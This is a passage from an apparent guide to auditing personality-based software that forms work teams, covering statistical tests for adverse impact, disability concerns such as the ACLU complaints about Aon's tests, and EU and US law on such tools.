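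Before the tool runs, the company and its worker representatives should write down which outcomes they will compare, and between which groups. Staff should rank the projects by how much they want to work on them, because managers don't always know which ones people want. The company also needs a lawful way to record each person's group, separately from the tool, because nobody can check outcomes by sex or ethnicity without that information.

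### How far apart do groups score?

Researchers usually report a gap between two groups as d, the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A d of 0.2 means the groups overlap almost completely. If you picked one person from each at random, the one from the group with the higher average would score higher about 56% of the time. With a d of 0.5, it would be about 64%.

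Foldes, Duehr and Ones (2008), in *Group Differences in Personality*, compared five racial groups in the United States, using data from 44 personality questionnaires and more than 700 effect sizes. Most of the gaps were negligible and unlikely to cause adverse impact. Some gaps on narrower traits, such as sociability, were moderate, so Foldes and colleagues concluded that choosing a personality test does not always avoid the problem. They also listed the traits that could put each group at a disadvantage:

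| Group | Traits that raise some concern |
|---|---|
| Black Americans | emotional stability, anxiety, extraversion, sociability |
| Asian Americans | emotional stability, even temper, extraversion, dominance, sociability, conscientiousness |
| Hispanic Americans | sociability |
| American Indians | emotional stability, extraversion |
| White Americans | conscientiousness (including achievement, caution and order), extraversion, self-esteem |

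Extraversion appears in four of the five rows, and the fifth has sociability, which is part of extraversion. Which group loses out therefore depends on who else works at the company, so a vendor can't certify a formula once as fair for every client.

Gaps between men and women on the five broad traits are usually between zero and half a standard deviation, with women tending to score higher on agreeableness and neuroticism. Broad traits can hide larger gaps in their components. Extraversion includes assertiveness, on which men tend to score higher, and warmth, on which women do, so the two gaps partly cancel out. A tool that picks leaders by assertiveness alone would therefore tend to favour men. Older adults tend to describe themselves as more agreeable and conscientious than young adults do, so a formula that rewards those traits may favour older staff.

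Defenders of personality tests point out that tests of cognitive ability produce much larger ethnic gaps. *Class Action Complaint* (2025), a lawsuit against the test seller Aon, puts the gap between Black and white test-takers at about 0.5 on two of Aon's memory tests, one of them taken by some 8,000 people. An employer that relied less on cognitive tests and more on personality would probably reduce adverse impact. The usual objection was that the employer would predict performance much less accurately. In *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, Sackett and colleagues found that earlier research had considerably overestimated how well cognitive tests predict performance, so that objection is now open to question.

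This is a good argument for replacing one test with the other. It doesn't apply to a tool such as EduTeams, which uses both, or to a company that previously formed teams without any test. The published gaps may also be wrong for a particular workforce. Bobko and Roth (2013) warn in *Reviewing, Categorizing, and Analyzing the Literature on Black-White Mean Differences* that estimates of these gaps have many of the same biases as estimates of validity. For a composition tool, the relevant gap is also the one among staff, which can differ from the gap among applicants.

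### What a small gap does when few people are chosen

The four-fifths rule comes from American guidelines on employee selection. The auditor divides each group's rate of favourable outcomes by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.80 suggests adverse impact but does not prove it.

Suppose a tool makes people team leaders if their assertiveness score is above a cut-off, and 20% of men reach it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the men's average. If the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower, the cut-off is 1.04 above theirs, and 14.9% of women reach it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 14.9 ÷ 20 = 0.74, which fails the rule. With a gap of 0.4, 10.7% of women reach the cut-off and the ratio is 0.54.

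The ratio falls as the places become scarcer:

| Share of the higher-scoring group chosen | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

A gap of 0.2 does little harm if half the staff get what they want, but it does more when fewer do. Choosing eight leaders from forty employees selects only 20% of them, and filling two places on a prestigious project selects 5%.

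Vendors may describe a gap as small when it is large enough to matter in selection. *Appendix A* of MHS's manual for the EQ-i 2.0, its emotional intelligence questionnaire, gives average scores of 105.7 for Black respondents, 104.3 for Hispanic or Latino respondents and 98.8 for white respondents. MHS calls the differences small because race and ethnicity account for only about 3% of the variation in scores. But the standard deviation is 14.7, so the gap between Black and white respondents is 0.47 standard deviations. If a tool chose the top 20% of Black respondents and applied the same cut-off to white respondents, it would select white respondents at about 0.47 times the rate of Black respondents.

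Small gaps can also add up. Suppose one group scores 0.2 standard deviations lower on each of four unrelated traits, and the tool adds the four scores. The group's total is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 lower, but the total's standard deviation is twice that of a single trait (the square root of 4), so the gap is 0.4 standard deviations. When the tool chooses a fifth of the other group, the ratio of selection rates drops from 0.74 to 0.54. If the traits overlap, as the Big Five do, the total gap is smaller but usually still larger than 0.2.

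Software can disadvantage a group even if its personality questionnaire is unbiased, because the performance ratings it learns to predict may already differ between groups. In the largest meta-analysis of its time, *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, McKay and McDaniel found that measured performance favoured white employees by 0.27 standard deviations, with a larger gap on more cognitively demanding measures. This average doesn't show how much of the gap comes from prejudiced ratings and how much from unequal training or other causes. If a vendor trains its software on such ratings and the predictions reproduce the full gap, a tool that chooses a fifth of white employees will choose Black employees at 0.67 times that rate.

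People sometimes apply the four-fifths rule to average scores, as does the lawsuit against Aon, which alleges that Black test-takers' average score was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The rule only makes sense for rates, because the ratio of two averages depends on how the test is scaled. If two groups average 40 and 52 points, the ratio is 0.77. If the publisher adds 100 points to everyone's score, it becomes 140 ÷ 152 = 0.92, although the same people pass. The lawsuit could still be right that Black test-takers are selected less often, since a gap of 0.5 standard deviations would produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.45 if an employer took the top fifth of the higher-scoring group.

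### Forty employees are too few

If a company picks eight leaders from 20 women and 20 men, only a split of four and four passes the four-fifths rule, because even three women and five men gives a ratio of 0.60. Drawing lots would produce an equal split only 31% of the time, so a fair method would fail the rule 69% of the time, with either women or men selected at too low a rate.

The reverse problem is just as serious. A strongly biased tool could pass every significance test that a company of this size can run. A split of six men and two women gives a ratio of 0.33, which looks bad, but drawing lots would produce a split at least that uneven 24% of the time. Only a split of seven to one or eight to zero would be statistically significant.

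The test becomes more reliable as the number of people grows, but slowly. A fair lottery would still break the rule 26% of the time with 400 employees and 80 leaders, but almost never with 4,000 employees and 800 leaders. An auditor needs about 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 14.9%.

If the tool uses the same scores in every round of projects, the same people become leaders each time, so pooling five rounds gives little more information than one. The extra rounds can still show whether the disadvantage is temporary or permanent for the people concerned.

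The software is a better source of data because it can propose many teams quickly. The vendor should have scores for thousands of people, along with their sex, age and ethnicity where they agreed to give them. The auditor draws forty of these people at random, has the tool form eight teams, records what each person is assigned, and repeats this a thousand times. This measures the formula's tendency far more precisely than one company's teams could. It doesn't cover the changes managers make to the proposals, so the company still has to record those and check whether they favour anyone.

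A shuffle test on the company's own teams works with any outcome in the earlier table. The auditor leaves the teams as they are, shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" among the forty employees 10,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. The report should give that count next to the ratio, along with the raw numbers, because "two of 20 women and six of 20 men" is harder to misread than 0.33.

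### Separating groups without knowing who is in them

Team-composition software can separate people by sex or ethnicity even if, as vendors often say, it never receives that information. The risk is greater if the software groups people with similar personalities, which the research on minimum agreeableness seems to support.

Suppose women score 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness, and half the staff are women. The tool ranks everyone by agreeableness and divides the list into eight teams. On average, men will make up about two-thirds of the lowest team and women about two-thirds of the highest. Even with a gap of 0.2, those shares are about 58%. The middle teams stay mixed.

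Putting agreeable women on the same team does not necessarily harm them, and the team may be a pleasant place to work. The harm comes later, when projects are assigned. A manager may give the demanding client to a team that seems tougher, or the most agreeable team may get the work that others have refused. The auditor should therefore check both the make-up of the teams and which projects they receive. A four-fifths ratio for projects can look acceptable in the first round even though the teams are already separated in a way that will cause trouble later.

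### When the questions touch on disability

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Law360 that vendors tend to ignore their products' effects on disabled people more than effects by race, gender or age.

The most detailed public dispute concerns Aon's ADEPT-15, a personality test that employers use in hiring and other decisions about staff. It does not compose teams, but ten of its 15 scales are based on the Big Five. Test-takers see two statements at a time and choose the one they agree with more, and their answers determine which pair comes next.

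The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon for deceptive marketing. Aon had advertised its tests as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact". It also said it had designed ADEPT-15 to have minimal differences by disability status, among other characteristics.

The ACLU argues that ADEPT-15 measures traits closely tied to autism, depression and anxiety. It compares the test's statements with two questionnaires that clinicians use to assess people for autism. One statement, as a test-taker remembered it, was "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." The autism questionnaires include almost the same item. Other ADEPT-15 statements concerned avoiding large groups and preferring predictability.

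The overlap is in scores as well as wording. The ACLU cites a 2019 meta-analysis that linked autism to higher neuroticism and lower scores on the other four Big Five traits. Another linked depression and anxiety to high neuroticism and low conscientiousness. A formula like the Ljubljana tool's, which rewards conscientiousness, extraversion and low neuroticism, would therefore tend to score autistic people lower on all three.

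According to the ACLU, Aon's 166-page technical documentation describes only one step for avoiding disability discrimination, which is a review of the test's statements by outside lawyers. The lawyers had words such as "seeing" and "hearing" replaced with words such as "noticing", which may help blind and deaf people but does nothing about autism or mental health. The ACLU also reports that when people took the test twice, two weeks apart, 10 of the 15 scales had retest correlations below 0.7. Aon itself advises employers not to invest in tests below that level.

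Aon told Legal Dive that its tests are intended to be fair to everyone, follow industry best practice and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines, and are only one of the screenings that clients use. Its marketing describes a case in which candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to those who did not. Comparing pass rates provides the right kind of evidence, but this comparison covers disabilities in general, and people with a mental health condition may be the least likely to report it.

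The ACLU's case also has a gap. It shows that autistic people would probably get different scores, but neither side gives pass rates for autistic applicants, which would settle the matter. ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024), which also covers ADEPT-15, says it is unknown whether Aon or its clients have analyzed those rates.

The ACLU also filed a charge with the EEOC on behalf of Dustin Jones, an autistic, biracial applicant. The EEOC dismissed the charge and notified Jones of his right to sue, which is not a ruling that the tests are fair. In December 2025, Jones filed the *Class Action Complaint* in Illinois against Aon and the employer, MarketStar. No ruling on his claims seems to have followed. They may be difficult to prove because Jones had interviews at MarketStar that he says went well, so the tests may not have decided the outcome.

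An employer can rarely calculate a four-fifths ratio for autism, because a company with forty employees may have only one or two autistic people, and they may not have told anyone. The auditor can instead ask the vendor for scores from volunteers with a diagnosis, and ask autistic people and clinical psychologists to review the questions. The auditor can also enter made-up employees into the software. If a made-up employee who avoids large groups and likes routine always ends up on the leftover team, the auditor has found a problem without needing any real employee's diagnosis. Staff also need to be able to skip the test without giving a reason and still get a fair placement.

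### The best predictor has the same problem

The Eyes Test, which predicted good team players in Weidmann and Deming's experiment, began as a test for autism and Asperger's, according to Harvard Magazine's *Picking Team Players*. A company could reasonably say that it wants people who understand their colleagues, and that the test measures this ability.

But a weak predictor excludes far more people than its predictions justify. Suppose that autistic employees score one standard deviation lower on the Eyes Test, and that the company picks the top 20% of its other employees. Only 3.3% of autistic employees would reach the same cut-off. The test's correlation with being a good team player was 0.17, so a gap of one standard deviation in test scores predicts a gap of 0.17 standard deviations in how much people contribute to a team. If the company could measure that contribution directly and again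 set the cut-off to pick the top 20% of other employees, about 16% of autistic employees would qualify.

Even this calculation is valid only if the test predicts as well for autistic people as for others. According to a research review cited by the ACLU, it may not, because such tests are built around how non-autistic people interact. Watching how people's teams perform, as Weidmann and Deming recommend, would be fairer.

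In October 2026, the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test in which candidates match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU says that Emotify closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism (ACLU, 2026).

### Why removing questions is not enough

Some gaps between groups' scores are real differences in personality, or at least in how people describe themselves. Others come from biased questions. To find biased questions, researchers compare people from different groups who have the same score on the rest of the scale. For example, they check whether women agree less with "I take charge" than equally assertive men.

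A biased question distorts scores most in short questionnaires. Suppose men and women are equally assertive, but one question, answered from 1 to 5, makes women score a point lower. This lowers women's average by 0.08 points on a 12-question scale and by 0.33 on a three-question scale. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the false gaps are 0.10 and 0.42 standard deviations. If the tool chooses a fifth of the men, it chooses women at 0.86 and 0.52 times the men's rate, respectively.

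Removing the question solves that problem, but the method compares each question with the others, so if all of them understate women's assertiveness equally, none will stand out. Removing questions also shortens the scale, which usually makes it less reliable. In adaptive tests like ADEPT-15, which draws on more than 1,000 statements, few members of a small group will have seen any particular pair, so there may be too little data to check it.

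A vendor may not be able to remove every question that autistic people tend to answer differently without changing what the test measures. It can delete the statement about reading faces, but a sociability scale has to include questions about whether people enjoy company, and autistic people will on average answer those differently, however carefully they are worded. That leaves the question of whether the work requires sociability at all.

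Vendors can also adjust the scores, for example by comparing women only with women. This removes both false and real gaps, and it treats people differently because of their sex, which may be unlawful in itself.

Team assignment offers a remedy that hiring often lacks. Many sets of teams have nearly the same score, so the auditor can use the tool to generate a hundred sets that score within 1% of the best and count each group's outcomes in every set. If one set distributes leading roles much more evenly, the company can use it and lose at most 1% of the score. A vendor who objects would have to show that this difference in score affects people's work.

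## What the law and testing standards require

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans employers from using personality scores to form teams. Both have laws that limit how employers do this, but legislators wrote most of these laws with hiring and firing in mind. An auditor has to check whether each law covers current employees and whether it requires evidence that the tool works.

### Why the EU treats these tools as high-risk

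The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. Point 4(b) of Annex III includes software intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list personality testing as one source of data on such traits. Their rationale is that complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, while repetitive ones can rule it out. One of their examples, software that scores a law firm's associates on their working habits and assigns client matters accordingly, resembles a team-composition tool.

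This point does not cover software that uses only objective job requirements. If the company with forty employees matched people to projects only by availability and professional licences, its software would not be high-risk, but adding personality scores would make it high-risk.

Software that picks people's projects by personality can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act even if it only makes recommendations. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess, but it doesn't exempt any system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. A tool that turns someone's answers into a conscientiousness score and uses it to pick their project is profiling them. The European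 Commission adds that a vendor can't avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a human to approve the result.

Vendors have two better arguments. The Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output, so a vendor whose tool applies a fixed formula written by people, as SynTeam does, may argue that the tool isn't legally AI. And a tool that only forms groups for a training day doesn't allocate anyone's work. Before the draft guidelines appeared, *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, also read the Act more narrowly than the Commission does, saying that tools for hiring, firing and managing staff are generally not high-risk. The guidelines could still change. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission took comments until 23 June 2026 and planned a final version afterwards.

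Classroom tools such as EduTeams are probably not high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, grading, deciding what level of education a student receives and watching for cheating, but not dividing a class into project groups.

For a high-risk tool, the Act divides the work between the vendor and the employer:

| Subject | Vendor ("provider") | Employer ("deployer") |
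|---|---|---|
| Data | state what the data are supposed to measure, and check them for bias | enter only relevant data |
| Accuracy | give accuracy figures in the instructions | follow the instructions |
| Human control | let people oversee and override the software | give this job to trained staff with the authority to do it |
| Information | write technical documentation | tell workers and their representatives before first use |
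| Afterwards | keep monitoring the product | monitor its use and keep logs for at least six months |

The duty to state what the data measure is close to psychologists' concept of validity. However, vendors of employment software assess their own compliance and report accuracy for the purpose they chose. A vendor could therefore meet the accuracy duty by predicting satisfaction well.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has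 been published* reports that the amendment also clarified the scope of a grace period. A tool on the market before December 2027 generally escapes the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so an auditor should ask when the vendor first sold the current version.

The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025. It covers software that reads emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, unless the software is used for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't cover software that infers emotions from the content of typed text. A personality trait is not an emotion, so the ban doesn't clearly cover a tool that infers extraversion from video. But if the tool first detects joy or anger and then converts it into a trait score, the vendor is at serious risk of violating the ban.

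### Data protection applies already

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personality scores whether or not the software counts as AI. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them, and consent is rarely a safe one, because employees can't easily refuse their boss. Most employers would have to rely on their "legitimate interests", which means showing that the processing is necessary for those interests and that employees' interests don't outweigh them. An employer with no evidence that the tool improves teams will struggle to show that the scores are necessary.

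Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions, but people can usually still ask for a human to review the decision. Nobody has settled whether being placed on a duller project is significant enough. A manager's signature may not take the decision outside Article 22. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply if a manager accepts every team the algorithm proposes. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an auditor should check the current text.

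The employer must also tell people what data it collects and why, and will usually have to assess the risks in writing before it starts profiling staff. Checking for bias is difficult because the GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health. However, the Omnibus lets employers, and not only vendors of high-risk systems, use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, provided they follow the safeguards.

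The EU may add more rules. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management, a subject the Commission had planned to cover in a Quality Jobs Act. Parliament's request creates no duties for employers. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, already restricts automated management, but only for people who work through digital platforms.

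### American federal law reaches assignments too

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, both in hiring and in the terms and conditions of a job. Its best-known case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), was partly about transfers within a company. Duke Power required a diploma or test scores from workers who wanted to move out of its lowest-paid department. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and it had not shown that the requirements were related to doing the jobs.

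Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) sets out its three steps. First, workers show that a particular practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the workers win if they can identify another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm. Forming teams by lot or by matching skills would be an obvious candidate.

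Title VII also forbids intentional discrimination. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a police officer challenging a transfer needed to show only "some harm", even though her rank and pay had stayed the same. SynTeam's gender term is therefore risky for an American employer, because it uses each person's sex to decide which team they join. Choosing among a hundred near-equal sets of teams by how many women lead teams carries a similar risk. It is safer to take legal advice and settle on a fairer formula using test data before the tool scores any real employee.

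The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, require an employer to produce evidence of a test's validity only if the test has an adverse impact. They cover hiring and promotion, and also selection for training or transfer if it leads to such decisions. Assignment to a project could therefore be covered if the company picks its managers from that project. Under the Guidelines, sales literature, testimonials and a test's popularity do not count as proof of validity, which would exclude most of what composition-tool vendors publish.

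### When a personality test is a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts tests that screen out disabled people. It also forbids medical examinations of current employees unless the examinations are job-related and necessary for the business. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), three brothers challenged a test that their employer used for promotions. It included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. Rent-A-Center replied that it had scored the answers for vocational purposes and that no psychologist had interpreted them. The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin still ruled that the test was a medical examination, because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness and could damage the careers of people who had one.

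The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, treats tests of honesty, tastes and habits as non-medical in its guidance, so an ordinary Big Five questionnaire is probably allowed. The Eyes Test is more likely to count as medical because it came out of autism research. Even a non-medical questionnaire can break the rule on screening people out, which is the concern behind the ACLU's complaint about Aon.

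### The federal retreat

Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact cases. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14281 told the EEOC to take all "appropriate action" to eliminate such claims from its enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The department believes an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. Under that standard, a modest correlation between conscientiousness and individual performance might be enough to defend a composition tool, whereas the Guidelines would require evidence about the decision the company actually makes.

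Critics reply that the opinion rewrites the law. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders object to its reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation.

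The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives target dates of November 2026 for a final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. Withdrawal would remove the official method of proving that a test is job-related. Employers would still have to prove job-relatedness if a worker sued and showed an adverse impact, so they have good reason to keep their validation records.

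Private plaintiffs can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving a right-to-sue notice. In a disparate-impact case, they can win remedies such as back pay and a court order to change the practice, but not damages for distress or to punish the employer. Someone who got a dull project at the same salary may have no back pay to claim, and few lawyers will take such a case for one person. The federal government's retreat therefore matters more for team assignment than for hiring.

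### States and cities

Illinois has one of the broadest rules. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion, selection for training, or the terms and conditions of employment. Employers that use AI for these purposes must also disclose it to workers.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems, including tests of personality and "cultural fit". They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether the employer did any. The state's privacy regulations go further for larger businesses whose software replaces human judgement. From January 2027, they explicitly cover the "allocation or assignment of work" and give workers a right to opt out. An employer can avoid offering the opt-out if it meets certain conditions, including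 that the software doesn't unlawfully discriminate and, unusually for a law, that it works for its purpose.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027 and focuses on "transparency, notice, recordkeeping, and human review", according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* lists hiring, promotion, pay and performance management among the decisions that employers should check. It is less certain whether the law covers team assignment. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says an adverse outcome is one that materially reduces access to an opportunity or worsens pay or another material term. Losing a prestigious project might qualify, but an ordinary reshuffle is unlikely to. The law also voids some contract terms that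 shift liability for discrimination between vendor and employer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known bias-audit law. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't cover age or disability. It applies to team assignment only if the tool is also screening people for promotion.

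| Rule | Covers team assignment? | Requires a bias count? | Requires evidence that the tool works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | yes, if based on personal traits | a check for bias, with no set formula | accuracy for the vendor's stated purpose |
| Title VII | yes, if it affects conditions or opportunities | no, but plaintiffs need figures | only after plaintiffs show adverse impact |
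| Uniform Guidelines | if it leads to promotion or similar | yes, in the employer's records | only if there is adverse impact |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | yes, if it affects terms or conditions | no | no |
| California civil rights rules | yes, if it affects terms or conditions | no | only as a defence |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | yes, if software replaces human judgement | no | only to avoid offering an opt-out |
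| Colorado (from January 2027) | possibly | no | no |
| New York City | only if it screens for promotion | yes, every year | no |

A vendor that advertises a completed bias audit has not shown that its tool measures personality or improves teams. Software that gave every employee a random score would be useless, but it would do well in a New York audit with enough people in it, since every group would score about the same. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That is true in court, but most workers never get to court, and the question comes up only after someone has found a gap between groups.

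### What professional standards add

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American associations in education and psychology (AERA, APA and NCME), call for validity evidence whether or not a test has an adverse impact. They require a clear statement of each intended use of a score and evidence to support it. An employer that uses a test in a new way is responsible for justifying that use and, if necessary, collecting more evidence.

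The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), apply the same approach to decisions about staff. In 2023 SIOP also recommended that AI-based assessments be fair and reliable, have content and scoring clearly related to the job, predict performance or another relevant outcome, and be documented well enough for someone else to check the work. SIOP wrote these recommendations for selecting individuals, so for a tool that composes teams, the outcome to predict should be team performance.

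ISO 10667, an international standard for assessing people at work, covers groups as well as individuals. One part sets out the client's duties and the other the provider's, so an employer can't leave everything to the vendor. None of these documents is law, but courts can use them to judge whether a test was sound. A company can also write them into its contract with the vendor, which may be the quickest way to make them binding.

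### One tool in Munich and Chicago

Suppose the company has twenty employees in Munich and twenty in Chicago. An American vendor's tool gives them all a Big Five questionnaire and proposes teams for four projects in each city. Managers nearly always accept the proposals.

In Munich, the GDPR applies as soon as an employee answers the first question. The company needs a legal basis, a written risk assessment and a clear notice to staff. If the employees have elected a works council, German law requires its consent to the questionnaire, and probably to the software if it can track behaviour or performance. The AI Act lets countries protect workers more strongly than it does, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so these rights will remain when the high-risk duties take effect. Those duties will apply to the American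 vendor too, because the Act also covers foreign providers whose output is used in the EU. German equality law also forbids indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

In Chicago, the company must tell staff that it uses AI if the assignments affect their terms or conditions of employment. Illinois law also requires it to make sure the results don't discriminate, and Title VII and the ADA apply because it has at least fifteen employees there. *Karraker* is binding on federal courts in Illinois, so the company should confirm that none of the questions come from a clinical test. New York's annual audit requirement doesn't apply. If the vendor later adds video scoring, the Munich office has to check whether the ban on emotion recognition covers it. The Chicago office may need people's written permission under Illinois's biometric privacy law before the software scans their faces.

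The company could do all this today without anyone showing that the tool's teams work better than random ones. But to meet the professional standards, it would need retest figures for this questionnaire, evidence that the formula predicts the performance of similar teams, and a comparison with how it forms teams now before using the tool for real assignments in either city. The same evidence would support the claim in Munich that the processing is necessary, and in Chicago it would be the company's main defence if the tool's assignments favoured one group.

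## Running the audit and reaching a verdict

Some checks in an audit take an afternoon and others take a year, so the quick ones should come first. The auditor should also find out whether the tool works before anyone weighs its benefits against its drawbacks. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reviewed 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven software and argued that even critics of such products often assume that they work. Audits of hiring tools, for example, concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product.

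| Step | What the auditor does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | writes down what the tool should improve and how the company will use it | the vendor won't commit to anything measurable |
| 2. Request documents | asks for the manual, retest data, formula, target and studies | the vendor refuses both documents and testing |
| 3. Grade the evidence | judges each of the five claims separately | good evidence contradicts a claim |
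| 4. Test the scores | has staff retake the questionnaire, or resubmits the same documents | the proposed teams no longer score better than random ones |
| 5. Run a trial | compares the tool with cheaper methods | the tool does no better |
| 6. Count outcomes by group | simulates assignments before the trial and counts real ones during it | one group loses out and no change to the tool prevents it |
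| 7. Decide | applies a rule written before the results came in | |
| 8. Monitor | keeps checking results, complaints and updates | the evidence no longer fits the current version |

### Put the claim in writing

"Better collaboration" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the teams, the outcome, the period and the comparison group. For example, the company could predict that, over six months, insurance teams formed by the tool will settle more claims without later correction than teams chosen at random. The company should also record who will see the scores, who can change a proposed team, and whether anyone may use the scores for other purposes, such as appraisals.

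Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, offer a template for auditing hiring tools that also works for tools that compose teams. The auditor records the tool's name, the stage at which the company uses it, its goal, data and function, the assumption behind it, and where that assumption comes from. Without the assumption and its source, an audit can confirm that a tool works as its designers intended even though the intention rests on a mistake. For Humantic AI, Sloane and colleagues recorded the assumption that personality predicts who fits a job, and traced it to the idea that personality is stable over time. Rhea and colleagues tested that idea by checking whether scores changed with the file format.

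Claims about the software can appear on its screens as well as in its brochures. If it displays "92% match" beside a proposed team, managers will take that to mean the team should work well. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks institutions to justify such claims too, and to set the standard of evidence before testing where they can.

The company must also decide whether to audit the software alone or the whole decision, including the managers' review. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's bias-audit law does not specify which. For team assignment, it is better to audit the whole decision, because employees work in the teams that managers approve, which may differ from those the software proposed.

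### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes for more work from a vendor has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and had a technical agency recheck a random sample of their readings. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

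Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. For particulates, auditors paid by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgement about validity.

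Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who does the audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | the people responsible for the system |
| 1 | another team under the same management |
| 2 | a separate organisation that the audited firm pays |
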